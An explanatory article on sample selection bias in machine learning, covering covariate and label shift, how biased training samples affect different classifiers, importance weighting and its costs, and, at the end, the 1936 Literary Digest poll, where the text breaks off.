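# Non-random training sets in machine learning and what they do to classifiers

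## Random samples, non-random samples and what selection changes

A classifier is a rule that takes an input, such as an X-ray, a loan application or the structure of a molecule, and returns a label, such as "fracture" or "will repay". A learning algorithm derives the rule from a training set, a collection of inputs whose labels are already known. The classifier's target population is the people, molecules or images it has to label. Most learning theory assumes that the training set is a random sample from the target population, but it seldom is. Surveys include only the people who answer, and a hospital has records only of its own patients. Sample selection bias occurs when the way examples enter the training set makes it differ from the target population. The harm it does depends more on what determined the selection than on how unbalanced the sample looks.

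### What random sampling guarantees

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the example of a teacher who wants to predict from homework grades which students will pass the final exam. The teacher has data from last year's students, where the input x is a student's grades and the label y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The simplest rule predicts a pass above some threshold grade. The teacher also needs to know how often the rule will be wrong about this year's students, and counting its mistakes on the students it was trained on underestimates this. For example, a rule that copies the result of the most similar student in the training set makes no mistakes on that set, because each student's closest match is that same student. So the teacher sets some of last year's students aside before training. They are the test set, and the share of them that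 the rule gets wrong is the held-out error.

Held-out error is a good guide to error in use if the examples are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.: every example comes from the same distribution, and no draw affects another. Each test student is then like one flip of a biased coin, which lands on "wrong" with a probability equal to the rule's expected error, meaning its average error over the target population. If nobody used the test set to choose the rule, the chance that the expected error exceeds the held-out error by ε or more is at most

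e^(−2mε²),

where m is the number of test examples. With 1,000 test students and a gap of five percentage points this comes to e^(−5), or about 0.7 percent. The size of the target population does not enter into it, and neither does the kind of classifier. Training benefits as well. Under the i.i.d. assumption, according to the position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), the correlations in the training data reappear with the same characteristics in the test data.

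*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists this assumption as one of three conditions for inferring expected error from held-out error. The other two are that the test data are independent of the model and that there are enough of them. The three conditions together are sufficient, but weaker versions are sometimes enough. A random sample from a finite population can be enough, and for time series it can be enough that the statistical properties stay constant.

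"Identically distributed" and "independent" are separate assumptions that fail in different ways. The teacher breaks the first by applying a rule learned from daytime students to an evening class of working adults, who hand in less homework but may know the material just as well. The test set still gives a sound estimate of the rule's error on daytime students, but the teacher needs its error on the evening class.

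Independence fails if the students work in groups of five, hand in identical homework, and pass or fail together. A thousand test students then provide only as much information as 200, and the bound on the probability of a five-point gap rises from 0.7 percent to 37 percent. The test result still estimates the right quantity, but with much more noise than the teacher believes. Seldin warns that in worse cases of dependence, the held-out error may never converge to the expected error, however many examples are collected.

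### The selection variable

Machine learning now uses the notation for selection from Zadrozny (2004), *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*. Every member of the target population has an input x, a label y and a selection variable s, which is 1 if that member enters the training set and 0 if not. The learner trains only on cases with s = 1, so it learns from P(x, y | s = 1) rather than the target distribution P(x, y).

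The selected examples can be i.i.d. and still come from a distribution other than the target population's. Randomly splitting a biased collection into a training set and a test set gives a reliable estimate of the error on cases like those selected, but doesn't reveal that the target population is different.

Economists had worked on the problem about 25 years earlier. In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1977, published in *Econometrica* in 1979), Heckman analysed wage data that exist only for women with jobs and proposed a correction for linear models.

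Zadrozny distinguished four cases by what s depends on:

- Nothing: P(s=1 | x, y) = P(s=1). The sample is random, only smaller than the population.
- The input alone: P(s=1 | x, y) = P(s=1 | x). Among people with the same x, those with y = 1 and those with y = 0 are equally likely to enter.
- The label alone: P(s=1 | x, y) = P(s=1 | y).
- Both, with no independence to rely on.

Statisticians who worked on incomplete records had already named most of these kinds of selection. If selection depends on neither the input x nor the label, the unselected cases are "missing completely at random". If it depends on x alone, they are "missing at random", a misleading name because the sample can be distorted by any amount as long as x accounts for the distortion. If it depends on both, they are "not missing at random". Zadrozny's list of equivalent terms omits selection on the label alone, so Moreno-Torres,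 Raeder and colleagues (2012) coined "missing at random-class" for that case in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*.

The vocabulary of missing data fits selection imperfectly. In the usual missing-data problem, one patient's record has a blank that data from similar patients can help fill. Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* that with selection, the label may be missing for an entire subpopulation, such as everyone who dropped out of a study, and there may be no similar patients whose data could fill the gap.

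### One town, four samples

A hypothetical town has 1,000 adults, half young and half old. Age is the only input, and y = 1 means high blood pressure. The rate is 0.20 among the young and 0.60 among the old, so 100 young people and 300 old people have the condition, and the rate for the town is 0.40. The table gives the rates in samples selected in each of the four ways.

| Selection depends on | Who enters the sample | Rate among young | Rate among old | Rate in whole sample |
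|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Whole town) | Everyone | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Nothing | Half of everyone | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Age | 90% of the young, 10% of the old | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Label | All with y = 1, half of those with y = 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Age and label | Young: all with y = 1, a quarter with y = 0. Old: a third with y = 1, half with y = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

**Selection on age.** Suppose an online questionnaire is nine times as likely to reach a young person as an old one. The sample then consists of 450 young people and 50 old ones, and its overall rate of 0.24 is badly off, but the rates within each age group are still correct. This is covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input), in which the mix of inputs differs between training and use while the probability of each label given x stays the same. Tasche (2022) proved in *Factorizable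 Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* that selection produces covariate shift if and only if s is independent of the label given the inputs.

A classifier that predicts the more common label in each age group would call the young healthy and the old hypertensive, and it would learn this same rule from the lopsided sample. The rule misclassifies 20 percent of the young and 40 percent of the old, or 30 percent of the town. But nine-tenths of the test cases from the same questionnaire are young, so the researcher would measure an error rate of only 22 percent and overestimate the classifier's accuracy in the town.

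Anyone who knows the age mix of the town can correct the estimate by weighting each age group's rate by its share of the population. Half of 0.20 plus half of 0.60 is 0.40. Importance weights extend this arithmetic to many inputs at once by making each training example count for more or less according to how likely it was to be selected.

All of this requires overlap, meaning that every kind of example in the target population has some chance of selection, or P(s=1 | x) > 0 for every x that occurs there. If the questionnaire had reached no old people, weighting could not make up for their absence, and their rate of 0.60 would have to come from another source or a guess. A tiny probability satisfies the condition, but a finite sample may still contain few or no examples of that kind. Even the 50 old people in the example give a rate with a standard error of about 0.07, against 0.02 for the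 young.

**Selection on the label.** Suppose instead that a clinic's register holds everyone with high blood pressure and half of those without it. The rates within the age groups are now wrong too, at 0.33 for the young and 0.75 for the old, but the mix of ages within each label is still right. In both the town and the register, a quarter of the people with the condition are young, as are two-thirds of those without it. This is label shift, which older papers call prior probability shift. The proportions of the labels differ between training and use, while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same.

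The selection also leaves the odds ratio between old and young people unchanged. In the town, the odds of high blood pressure are 0.25 for a young person and 1.5 for an old one, a ratio of six. In the register, the odds are 0.5 and 3, and the ratio is still six. The selection has doubled the odds for everybody, so a researcher who learns from another source that the rate in the town is 0.40 can work out the factor and correct for it.

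Undoing it requires knowing that the label drove the selection. The register contains 300 young people and 400 old ones. Someone who noticed the surplus of old people might mistake it for covariate shift and reweight by age, which gives 0.54, hardly better than the uncorrected 0.57. Tasche stresses that when labels from the target population are unavailable, as is normal, it is impossible to tell from the data which kind of shift has occurred. The choice has to be based on knowledge of how the data came about.

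Selection on the label can also make the classifier itself worse. If the register kept only a fifth of the healthy people, it would hold 100 young people with hypertension and 80 without, and the best rule for the register would be to call everyone hypertensive. That rule is wrong for 23 percent of held-out cases from the register and 60 percent of people in the town.

### When the sample cannot reveal the rates

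The last row of the table describes a clinic that young people visit mostly when they are ill and old people mostly when they are well enough to travel. The clinic's sample has 100 people in each combination of age and label, so age appears unrelated to blood pressure. But different towns with different visiting habits would yield the same sample of 400. Each cell in the table below gives the number of people in the town and the share of them who enter the sample.

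| | Young, y = 1 | Young, y = 0 | Old, y = 1 | Old, y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original town | 100 (all) | 400 (1/4) | 300 (1/3) | 200 (1/2) |
| Town where age is irrelevant | 250 (2/5) | 250 (2/5) | 250 (2/5) | 250 (2/5) |
| Town with the rates reversed | 300 (1/3) | 200 (1/2) | 100 (all) | 400 (1/4) |
| Sample from any of them | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The usual checks cannot determine which of the three towns the sample came from. Each town is half young, and the sample includes 40 percent of the young and 40 percent of the old, so it matches the population on age exactly. The overall rate of 0.40 would rule out the town where age is irrelevant, but it fits both the original town and its mirror image, and a classifier that is right about one of those two is wrong about the other.

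Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) proved in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* that, without outside data or further assumptions, P(y | x) can be recovered from the selected sample if and only if selection is independent of y given x. Their proof uses the same device of two populations with the same distribution of selected cases but different P(y | x). Selection on the label alone also violates this condition, which is why the clinic's register had to be combined with the town's overall rate from another source.

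In a formula that Tasche takes from earlier work, the true rate in an age group equals the rate among the selected times the share selected, plus the rate among the unselected times the share unselected. For the young, this is 0.50 × 0.4 plus an unknown rate × 0.6. The unknown rate can be anything from 0 to 1, so the true rate is between 0.20 and 0.80, and the same range holds for the old. Narrowing this range requires labels for people who never came to the clinic, or an assumption about them.

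Another solution is to record whatever drove the selection. If illness and ability to travel explain who comes, then among people of the same age, illness and mobility, those with high blood pressure may be as likely to come as the rest. If they are, adding these variables to the inputs turns the problem back into selection on the input. Bareinboim and colleagues show that the researcher can then combine the rates of high blood pressure within each group, taken from the biased sample, with the group sizes from an unbiased source such as a census.

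Which of the four cases applies therefore depends on which variables the dataset records as well as on how the sample was selected. If the online questionnaire data had no age column, the harmless selection on age would become selection that favours healthy people, since 63 percent of people without high blood pressure enter the sample and only 30 percent of those with it. In Zadrozny's medical example, a model of a treatment's side effects needs as inputs all the variables that doctors use to decide who gets treated, including those with no bearing on side effects. Zadrozny concedes that including them all is often impossible, but defends selection on the input as a working assumption because it is more realistic than assuming no selection at all. That seems a fair reason to prefer it, but it is not evidence that either assumption holds in a given dataset.

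### Why more data of the same kind does not help

An estimate from a sample can be wrong for two reasons. Chance scatters estimates around a central value, and selection can move that value away from the truth. Collecting more data reduces only the scatter. With 100 answers to the online questionnaire, the estimated rate of high blood pressure is 0.24, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.08. With 10,000 answers from a larger town of the same make-up, the estimate is still 0.24 and the margin is 0.008. The true rate, 0.40, is outside both intervals, but the narrower one would make the researcher more confident in the wrong estimate.

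More data can sharpen estimates of whatever selection left unchanged. Under covariate shift with overlap, that includes the rate within each age group. The larger questionnaire helps here because it brings in 1,000 old people, which reduces the standard error of their rate to about 0.015. When selection depends on age and label together, the rates within the groups also converge, but to the wrong values. A million people who reached the clinic in the way described would give an estimated rate of 0.50 in both age groups, to within about 0.001, while the population rates are 0.20 and 0.60.

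## Which classifiers a biased sample harms, tested on census data

When selection depends only on the inputs x, the probability of each label given x doesn't change, so a learning algorithm that recovered this probability exactly would lose only some precision where examples are scarce. Real algorithms only approximate it, and some approximations depend on how many examples of each kind the training set contains. In 2004 Zadrozny compared four common algorithms on census records, using training samples that heavily overrepresented young people.

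### Four learners on the Adult data

The Adult dataset is a standard set of records from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict from age, education, occupation and similar inputs whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Zadrozny treated the dataset as an unbiased population and made people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training sample as people over 30. For each of several sample sizes up to about 20,000, Zadrozny drew 50 biased and 50 unbiased samples, trained every learner on each sample, and measured the error on the full test set, which had the original mix of ages. Selection depended only on age, which was one of the inputs, so this was covariate shift by construction.

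Logistic regression multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. It had a higher error when trained on biased samples than on unbiased ones, but the difference shrank as the samples grew.

Naive Bayes counts how common each input value is among the people with each label, then multiplies these frequencies as if the inputs were unrelated within a label. It was very sensitive to the bias, and its error on biased samples rose with more training examples.

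C4.5 builds a decision tree, which sorts people by one question at a time, such as whether they are married. It then predicts the more common label in the group, or leaf, where a person ends up. Zadrozny expected the bias to harm C4.5 and was surprised by how well it did.

A support vector machine draws a boundary between the two labels with as wide a margin as possible on either side. Zadrozny used the soft-margin version, which allows some examples on the wrong side but penalizes them. Its error fell with more data, but the gap in error between biased and unbiased samples remained.

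These results come from one dataset with one kind of selection, so they can't support a general ranking of the four classifiers. They are useful for distinguishing a gap that closes with more data from one that doesn't.

### Local and global learners

Zadrozny explained the contrast by dividing learners into local and global. With unlimited training data, a local learner's output depends only on P(y | x), while a global learner's output also depends on P(x), the distribution of inputs. Selection based only on the input changes P(x) but not P(y | x), so with unlimited data it should harm only global learners.

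Logistic regression looks local. Its model is

P(y=1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ))),

and on a selected sample it estimates P(y=1 | x, s=1) instead. By Bayes' rule,

P(y | x, s=1) = P(y | x) · P(s=1 | x, y) / P(s=1 | x).

If selection depends on x alone, the two selection probabilities are equal and cancel, so the curve that logistic regression estimates is the same in the sample as in the population. Zadrozny illustrated this with 1,000 artificial points whose labels followed a logistic curve. A selection that left few points on the negative side hardly changed the fitted curve.

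A classifier that applied Bayes' rule with the exact frequency of every combination of inputs would be local for the same reason. It would compute P(x | y) · P(y) / P(x) from the sample, and all three terms would be wrong, but their errors would cancel. The errors generally don't cancel in naive Bayes, because it replaces P(x | y) with the product P(x₁ | y) · P(x₂ | y) · ….

In an invented example of this failure, a town has equal numbers of young, middle-aged and old people, of whom 20, 40 and 60 percent have high blood pressure. The records give each person's age group and the matching range of birth years, which repeats the same information. Naive Bayes starts from the overall odds of high blood pressure in the sample, o, and multiplies them once for each input by oₓ/o, where oₓ is the true odds in the person's age group. One adjustment would give the correct odds, oₓ, but the duplicate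 input adds a second, giving oₓ²/o. This result depends on o, and therefore on who is in the sample.

For the middle-aged, oₓ is 2/3. In a random sample o is also 2/3, and naive Bayes correctly estimates their rate of hypertension at 40 percent. If the young are nine times as likely to enter the sample as everyone else, the overall rate in the sample drops to 25 percent and o to 0.34. Naive Bayes then estimates the rate for the middle-aged at 57 percent and labels all of them hypertensive. With a small biased sample, it will sometimes get them right by luck, but with a large one it almost never will. A similar effect may explain why naive Bayes got worse with more data on the Adult records, which list education twice, as a name and as a number.

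The soft-margin support vector machine is global because it adds up penalties over all the training examples. If most of the examples are young people, a boundary that classifies them well keeps the total low, even if it classifies older people badly. The hard-margin version requires a boundary that separates the labels without mistakes, so it has no penalties to add, and Zadrozny classed it as local.

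Zadrozny also classed decision trees as global, even though C4.5 did well. C4.5 chooses each question by how well the answers separate the labels in the sample. A question about marriage groups together people of all ages, so how well it separates the labels depends on the mix of ages. Zadrozny's tentative explanation for the good result was that the bias distorts the choice of questions but not the proportions of the labels in the leaves.

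### A straight line on a curve

The argument for logistic regression is incomplete because the method can only produce curves of one shape. The true curve is the same in the sample as in the population, but it may not have that shape.

In a simpler case, the true relation is y = x², and a researcher fits a straight line by least squares, which minimizes the average squared error. If the training examples are spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, the best line is y = x − 1/6. If they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, it is y = 3x − 13/6. The true relation is the same in both cases, but at x = 2, where the true value is 4, the first line gives 1.8 and the second gives 3.8. More examples between 0 and 1 would make the estimate of the first line more precise but would not bring its prediction at x = 2 closer to 4. The fitted line also shifts, though less, if the examples cover the whole range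 but are concentrated in one part of it. If the true relation were a straight line, examples from either range would lead to that line.

Logistic regression also fits a straight line, but to the logarithm of the odds. It is safe from selection on the inputs only if the model is well-specified, meaning that the model family contains the true relation between inputs and labels. The model is probably not well-specified for the Adult data, because earnings tend to rise until middle age and then level off or fall, which a single coefficient for age cannot express. The gap closed anyway, perhaps because the error rate depends only on whether each estimated probability falls on the correct side of 50 percent, and a moderately wrong curve can still put most people on the correct side.

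In *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias* (2005), Fan, Davidson and colleagues, including Zadrozny, revised the classification, arguing that most learners are local on some datasets and global on others. A learner is local on a dataset if its model family contains the true relation, and global otherwise.

They supported this by testing the supposedly global learners on artificial data. For naive Bayes, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 examples with 20 true-or-false inputs. One input determined the probability of the label, and the selection depended on a different one. For decision trees, half of the inputs determined the label, and the selection depended on an input from the other half. Biased and unbiased training sets gave the same accuracy in both tests. These were the easiest possible conditions, since the selection had nothing to do with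 the label, but the results show that neither learner is always global.

To test the opposite claim, that selection can harm the supposedly local learners, they used messages from internet discussion groups. The classifiers had to predict which of two groups a message came from, based on ten informative words. Training on the earlier 60 percent of the messages and testing on the later 40 percent made the sample biased, because topics change over time. For example, "Waco" was frequent in the early messages about guns and absent from the later ones. For the unbiased comparison, they shuffled all the messages before splitting them. The table shows how many percentage points the error rose (+) or fell (−) under the biased split.

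| Groups to tell apart | Naive Bayes | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball, hockey | +2.4 | +2.4 | −0.5 | +1.3 |
| Christianity, items for sale | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Motorcycles, guns | −1.0 | +2.6 | +0.3 | −1.2 |
| Middle East, guns | −0.3 | +9.8 | +0.15 | +3.0 |
| Middle East, electronics | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Macintosh computers, religion | +1.7 | +4.3 | −0.4 | +0.7 |

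Fan and colleagues concluded that the bias had harmed both logistic regression and the support vector machine on three of the six pairs. The figures hardly support this for logistic regression, whose error never changed by more than half a point and fell on four pairs. The decision tree, which was so robust on the Adult data, nearly doubled its error on one pair, from 10.5 to 20.3 percent. All four learners have identical errors on the Middle East and electronics pair, which looks like a copying mistake. The revision is right in principle, as the example of fitting a straight line to a curve proves, but this experiment is weak evidence that the bias does logistic regression much harm in practice.

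It is also doubtful that the messages were selected on the input alone. Fan and colleagues inferred this because the labels were equally common in the earlier and later messages, but selection that also depends on the label can leave the overall label rate unchanged. In the town with 500 young and 500 old people, where 20 percent of the young and 60 percent of the old have high blood pressure, a clinic could see 80 people with the condition and 120 without it from each age group. Its sample would match the town's overall rate of 40 percent but have the wrong rate for both groups.

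Evidence from other data is more favourable to decision trees. In *Detecting Fractures in Classifier Performance* (2007), Cieslak and Chawla trained four learners on random samples from nine datasets, then removed the quarter or half of the test examples with the highest values of one input. They compared accuracy on the trimmed and untrimmed test data. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the majority label of the most similar training examples, seemed less sensitive to the trimming than support vector machines and naive Bayes. But even the best possible rule changes in accuracy if the remaining cases are easier or harder than the ones removed, so this comparison doesn't isolate harm to the classifier.

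### Weighting the examples

If the selection probabilities are known, a correction exists that doesn't depend on the learner or on whether its model is well-specified. It gives each selected example the importance weight

w(x) = P(s=1) / P(s=1 | x).

For the online questionnaire that reached 90 percent of the town's young people and 10 percent of the old, the overall selection probability is 0.5. A young person gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and an old person gets 0.5/0.1, or 5.

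The loss ℓ(h(x), y) measures how bad the prediction h(x) is when the label is y. It might be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. According to Zadrozny's correction theorem, the expected weighted loss on the selected sample equals the expected unweighted loss in the population.

1. The expected weighted loss on the selected sample is the sum, over all x and y, of w(x) · ℓ(h(x), y) · P(x, y | s=1).
2. By Bayes' rule, P(x, y | s=1) = P(s=1 | x, y) · P(x, y) / P(s=1). Selection depends on x alone, so P(s=1 | x) can replace P(s=1 | x, y).
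3. Multiplying by w(x) cancels both P(s=1 | x) and P(s=1). What remains is the sum of ℓ(h(x), y) · P(x, y), the expected loss in the population.

The second step fails if the label also influences selection, and the third fails without overlap.

The proof holds for any h and ℓ, so it covers naive Bayes as well as logistic regression. Weighting doesn't fix a misspecified model, however. A straight line fitted to curved data with weights is the best line for the population, but it still can't follow the curve. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues note in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) that most algorithms, including decision trees, logistic regression and support vector machines, accept weighted examples directly. For the rest, Zadrozny recommends a method based on rejection sampling, which keeps each example with a probability proportional to its weight and trains on those that remain.

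The same weights correct a test score. On the questionnaire's 450 young people and 50 old ones, the rule that is wrong for 20 percent of the young and 40 percent of the old had a measured error of 22 percent. With the weights, the measured error becomes (450 × 0.56 × 0.20 + 50 × 5 × 0.40) / 500, or 30 percent, which is the rule's true error in the town. Zadrozny considers this use more important than weighting in training, because selection distorts the measured error of every classifier, local or global. That seems right, and correcting the score also takes less work because it doesn't require retraining.

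Zadrozny demonstrated the correction with records of donations to a charity. The average donation in the full data was $15.62. Zadrozny kept donors from the four lower income levels with probability 0.3 and those from the four upper levels with probability 0.9, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. People with higher incomes gave more, so the unweighted averages were consistently too high. The weighted averages centred on $15.62 but varied slightly more. The test used exact selection probabilities, which are seldom known outside an experiment.

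### Where the selection probabilities come from

A researcher can estimate P(s=1 | x) without labels, using a sample of inputs from the whole population and a record of which ones entered the training set. In Zadrozny's medical example, the outcome of a treatment is known only for patients who received it, but hospitals also have the other patients' symptoms. The researcher can therefore train a classifier on the symptoms of both groups, with s as the label, to output the probability that s = 1 for each patient.

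If x takes only a few values, the probabilities can be estimated by counting. In the town, 50 of the 500 old people answered the questionnaire, so the estimated probability that an old person answers is 0.1. With continuous inputs almost every example is unique, so Cortes and colleagues first group similar examples into clusters and count within each cluster. Only the training examples need estimates, because only they are weighted.

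Sometimes no unbiased sample of inputs is available. In *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples*, Laforgue and Clémençon (2019) combine several overlapping biased samples whose selection rules are known up to a constant. Suppose one survey covers everybody under 50 and another everybody over 30. In the first, three-fifths of the people are under 30 and two-fifths are between 30 and 50. In the second, half are between 30 and 50 and half are over 50. Because both surveys include the middle group, we can work out that the three groups make up the population in the ratio 3:2:2. The general method finds such ratios by solving a system of equations, and it allows selection rules that depend on the label. It still requires the rules themselves, and Laforgue and Clémençon maintain that no method can offer statistical guarantees without some understanding of how the selection worked.

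### What weighting costs

Weighting removes bias by leaning on the examples that selection made scarce, and scarce examples are noisy. Take 100 people from a population that is half young and half old, with 90 young people in the sample and 10 old ones. Weights of 1 for the young and 9 for the old restore the balance. (Only the ratio of the weights matters for an average.) If every observation has the same variance v, the weighted average has variance v · Σw² / (Σw)². An unweighted average of k observations has variance v/k. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally accurate estimate, is therefore

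(Σw)² / Σw² = (90 × 1 + 10 × 9)² / (90 × 1² + 10 × 9²) = 180² / 900 = 36.

Weighting has removed almost two-thirds of the sample's precision. With 99 young people and one old person, who would need a weight of 99, the effective sample size is 4, and one person's answer accounts for half the result. Milder selection loses much less precision. With the selection probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9 in the charity data, the effective size is 75 percent of the actual size, which fits the slight extra scatter that Zadrozny saw.

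A common compromise is to raise every weight to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). A power of one half turns the weights of 1 and 9 into 1 and 3, which raises the effective size from 36 to 80. But the old then account for only a quarter of the total weight instead of the half they should, so some of the bias comes back.

### Wrong weights and kernel mean matching

So far the weights have been correct. Cortes and colleagues asked how much harm errors in the estimated weights can do. Their answer applies to learners, such as support vector machines, that penalise complicated solutions and compare examples through a kernel, a function measuring the similarity of two inputs.

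The argument has two halves. A learner in this family is stable: if the weights change slightly, the loss at any point changes by at most a fixed multiple of the total change in the weights. And the estimated selection frequencies approach the true ones as the number of unlabelled examples, n, increases. Put together, these give a limit on the difference in expected loss between a classifier trained with estimated weights and one trained with perfect weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is no more than

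(σ²κ²B² / 2λ) · √((log 2m′ + log(1/δ)) / (p₀n)).

Here λ is the strength of the penalty on complicated solutions, σ measures how much the loss changes when the prediction changes, κ limits the size of the kernel, and m′ is the number of distinct inputs in the training set. B and p₀ matter most in practice. B is the largest value of 1/P(s=1 | x), true or estimated, among the training examples, and p₀ is the probability of the rarest kind of input. The product p₀n is roughly the number of times the rarest kind appears in the unlabelled data, so a huge unlabelled sample helps little if it contains only a few people like the ones with the largest weights.

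The limit depends on the square of B, the largest weight. If the selection probability of the least likely group falls from 1/10 to 1/100, B² grows a hundredfold, and holding the limit steady would take 10,000 times as many unlabelled examples of the rarest kind. If the weights have no maximum, the limit is useless. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) develops estimates for that situation.

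Because the bound compares estimated weights with perfect ones, a small value means that estimating the weights did little damage. It doesn't show that weighting was better than using no weights.

Kernel mean matching, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2006, finds weights without estimating any selection probabilities. It chooses them so that weighted averages in the training set agree with plain averages in an unlabelled sample from the population. Matching the average age would be a start, but many sets of weights would achieve that. The kernel implicitly turns each input into a long list of features, Φ(x), and the method minimises the distance between two averages of these features:

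‖ (1/m) Σ wᵢΦ(xᵢ) − (1/n) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ) ‖.

The first sum runs over the m training examples and the second over the n unlabelled ones. Each weight must lie between 0 and a fixed maximum, and the weights must average about 1. For a rich enough kernel, two distributions with the same average features are identical, so weights that matched the averages exactly would reproduce the population's mix of inputs.

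Cortes and colleagues compared the methods on nine datasets where the task was to predict a number, such as a house price. They biased each sample in a known way, so they could also compute the ideal weights. Weights from clusters gave a lower error than no weights on all nine datasets, but kernel mean matching gave a higher error on four. On a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1, the error for California house prices was 0.395 without weights, 0.375 with cluster weights, 0.360 with ideal weights and 0.595 with kernel mean matching.

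Both results need some discounting. For each dataset, Cortes and colleagues tried ten selection rules and kept the one under which ideal weights helped most, so the experiment favoured correction. They ran kernel mean matching with fixed settings because it can't produce weights for held-out examples and they knew of no principled way to tune it. Kernel mean matching does better in theory. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) cites a 2012 proof by Yu and Szepesvári that estimates based on kernel mean matching generally converge faster than those that plug in a fitted regression.

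### When unweighted training is already the best choice

Weighting reduces precision, so it makes sense only if it removes a bias that matters. A well-specified model has no such bias. Logistic regression is normally fitted by maximum likelihood, which picks the coefficients that make the observed labels most probable. Shimodaira showed in 2000 that, if the model is well specified, no weighted version of maximum likelihood does better than the ordinary one with large enough samples.

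Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the result to finite samples and to all algorithms. Under some regularity conditions and with enough data, no method that learns from the selected labels can improve on the worst-case performance of unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. Their result covers logistic regression and doesn't require the importance weights to be bounded.

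The shift still increases the error. In one example, a linear regression has d inputs, each with a standard normal distribution in training. In the target population, the inputs have the same spread, but their centre has moved by a distance a. The excess error is then proportional to (a² + d)/n, compared with d/n without the shift. With ten inputs and a shift of three standard deviations, the researcher needs about twice as many examples to reach the same accuracy, and no weighting scheme can avoid this.

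*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) gives an exact result for linear models with equally noisy observations. If the model is correct, the expected error of ordinary least squares in the target population is no higher than that of weighted least squares with any power of the weights. Every example then carries information about the same line, so giving some examples less weight wastes information.

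If the model is misspecified, weighting reduces bias but can make the estimates noisier. Ge and colleagues prove that in some such cases unweighted training settles on the wrong answer however much data it gets, while weighted training finds the best answer the model allows. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which they fitted a linear model to a relation with cubic terms. Unweighted fitting did well when the sample was small and the data noisy, but did worse relative to weighting as the noise decreased.

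They found the same tension in real data when they used samples of 50 to 200 American births from 2016 to predict birth weights in 2024. At all four sample sizes, full weighting did worse than no weighting, though the differences were small, and smallest with 200 births. A mixture of models fitted with different powers of the weights, in proportions chosen from the data, did best at every size. The noise from weighting does the most harm in samples this small, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen with 20,000 census records.

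Ge and colleagues suggest that well-specified models are becoming the normal case, because large modern models are flexible enough to approximate almost any relation. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) argues, however, that flexible models can be misspecified too. For flexible models, the size of the importance weights also matters, not only the fit of the model. Ge and colleagues cite work by Ma and colleagues on kernel ridge regression, a flexible method that penalises complicated curves. When the weights have an upper limit, the unweighted version with a well-chosen penalty is optimal. When they have no limit but a finite variance, the optimal version uses weights but caps the largest ones.

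The shift may also have nothing to do with the label. Suppose selection depends on age, but age adds nothing to a prediction once education and occupation are known. Weighting by age then increases the variance without correcting any bias, even if the weights are exactly right. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore learn a short summary of the inputs that keeps what is relevant to the label, and compute the weights from that summary alone.

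In theory, summarizing the inputs can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. With n training examples and p inputs, the upper limit on the excess error shrinks in proportion to n^(−β/(2β+p)), where β measures how smooth the true relation is. With a summary of d numbers, d replaces p. For β = 1, halving the limit takes about four million times as much data with 20 inputs, but only 16 times as much with a summary of two numbers. On six real and synthetic datasets, the method had higher average accuracy than the three variants that left out the summary, the weights, or both.

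This qualifies Zadrozny's advice to include among the inputs every variable that affects selection. A variable that affects selection and also helps predict the label has to stay, or the correction fails. A variable that affects only selection is better left out of the weights. Using the selected data to tell the two kinds apart is risky, because a summary that drops something relevant brings back the bias the weights were meant to remove.

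## Opinion polls with unrepresentative respondents

Polls are useful for studying selection because an election or an official count sometimes reveals the true answer for the whole population. Researchers can then measure the error that selection caused, which is rarely possible with a training set. The results also apply to classifiers, because a poll's estimate and a classifier's error rate are both averages over a sample.

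### The Literary Digest poll of 1936

The *Literary Digest*, an American weekly that went out of business in 1938, correctly predicted the winner of every presidential election from 1916 to 1932 by mailing out postcards as mock ballots. In 1936 it sent about 10 million and got nearly 2.4 million back. History Matters gives the final count as 1,293,669 for the Republican Alf Landon and 972,897 for President Franklin Roosevelt. The magazine forecast 54 percent of the vote for Landon and 41 percent for Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won with 61 percent. Counting only the two main candidates, Roosevelt received 42.9 percent in the poll and 62.5 percent in the election, an error of 19.6 points.

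The textbook explanation for the *Literary Digest*'s polling error in 1936 is that its mailing list was unrepresentative. Most of the addresses came from telephone directories and car registrations, and in the Depression people with telephones and cars were better off than average and supposedly Republican. George Gallup, whose new polling firm had outperformed the *Digest*, promoted this explanation for decades. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, argues that most of the error came from differences between the people who returned their cards and those who didn't.

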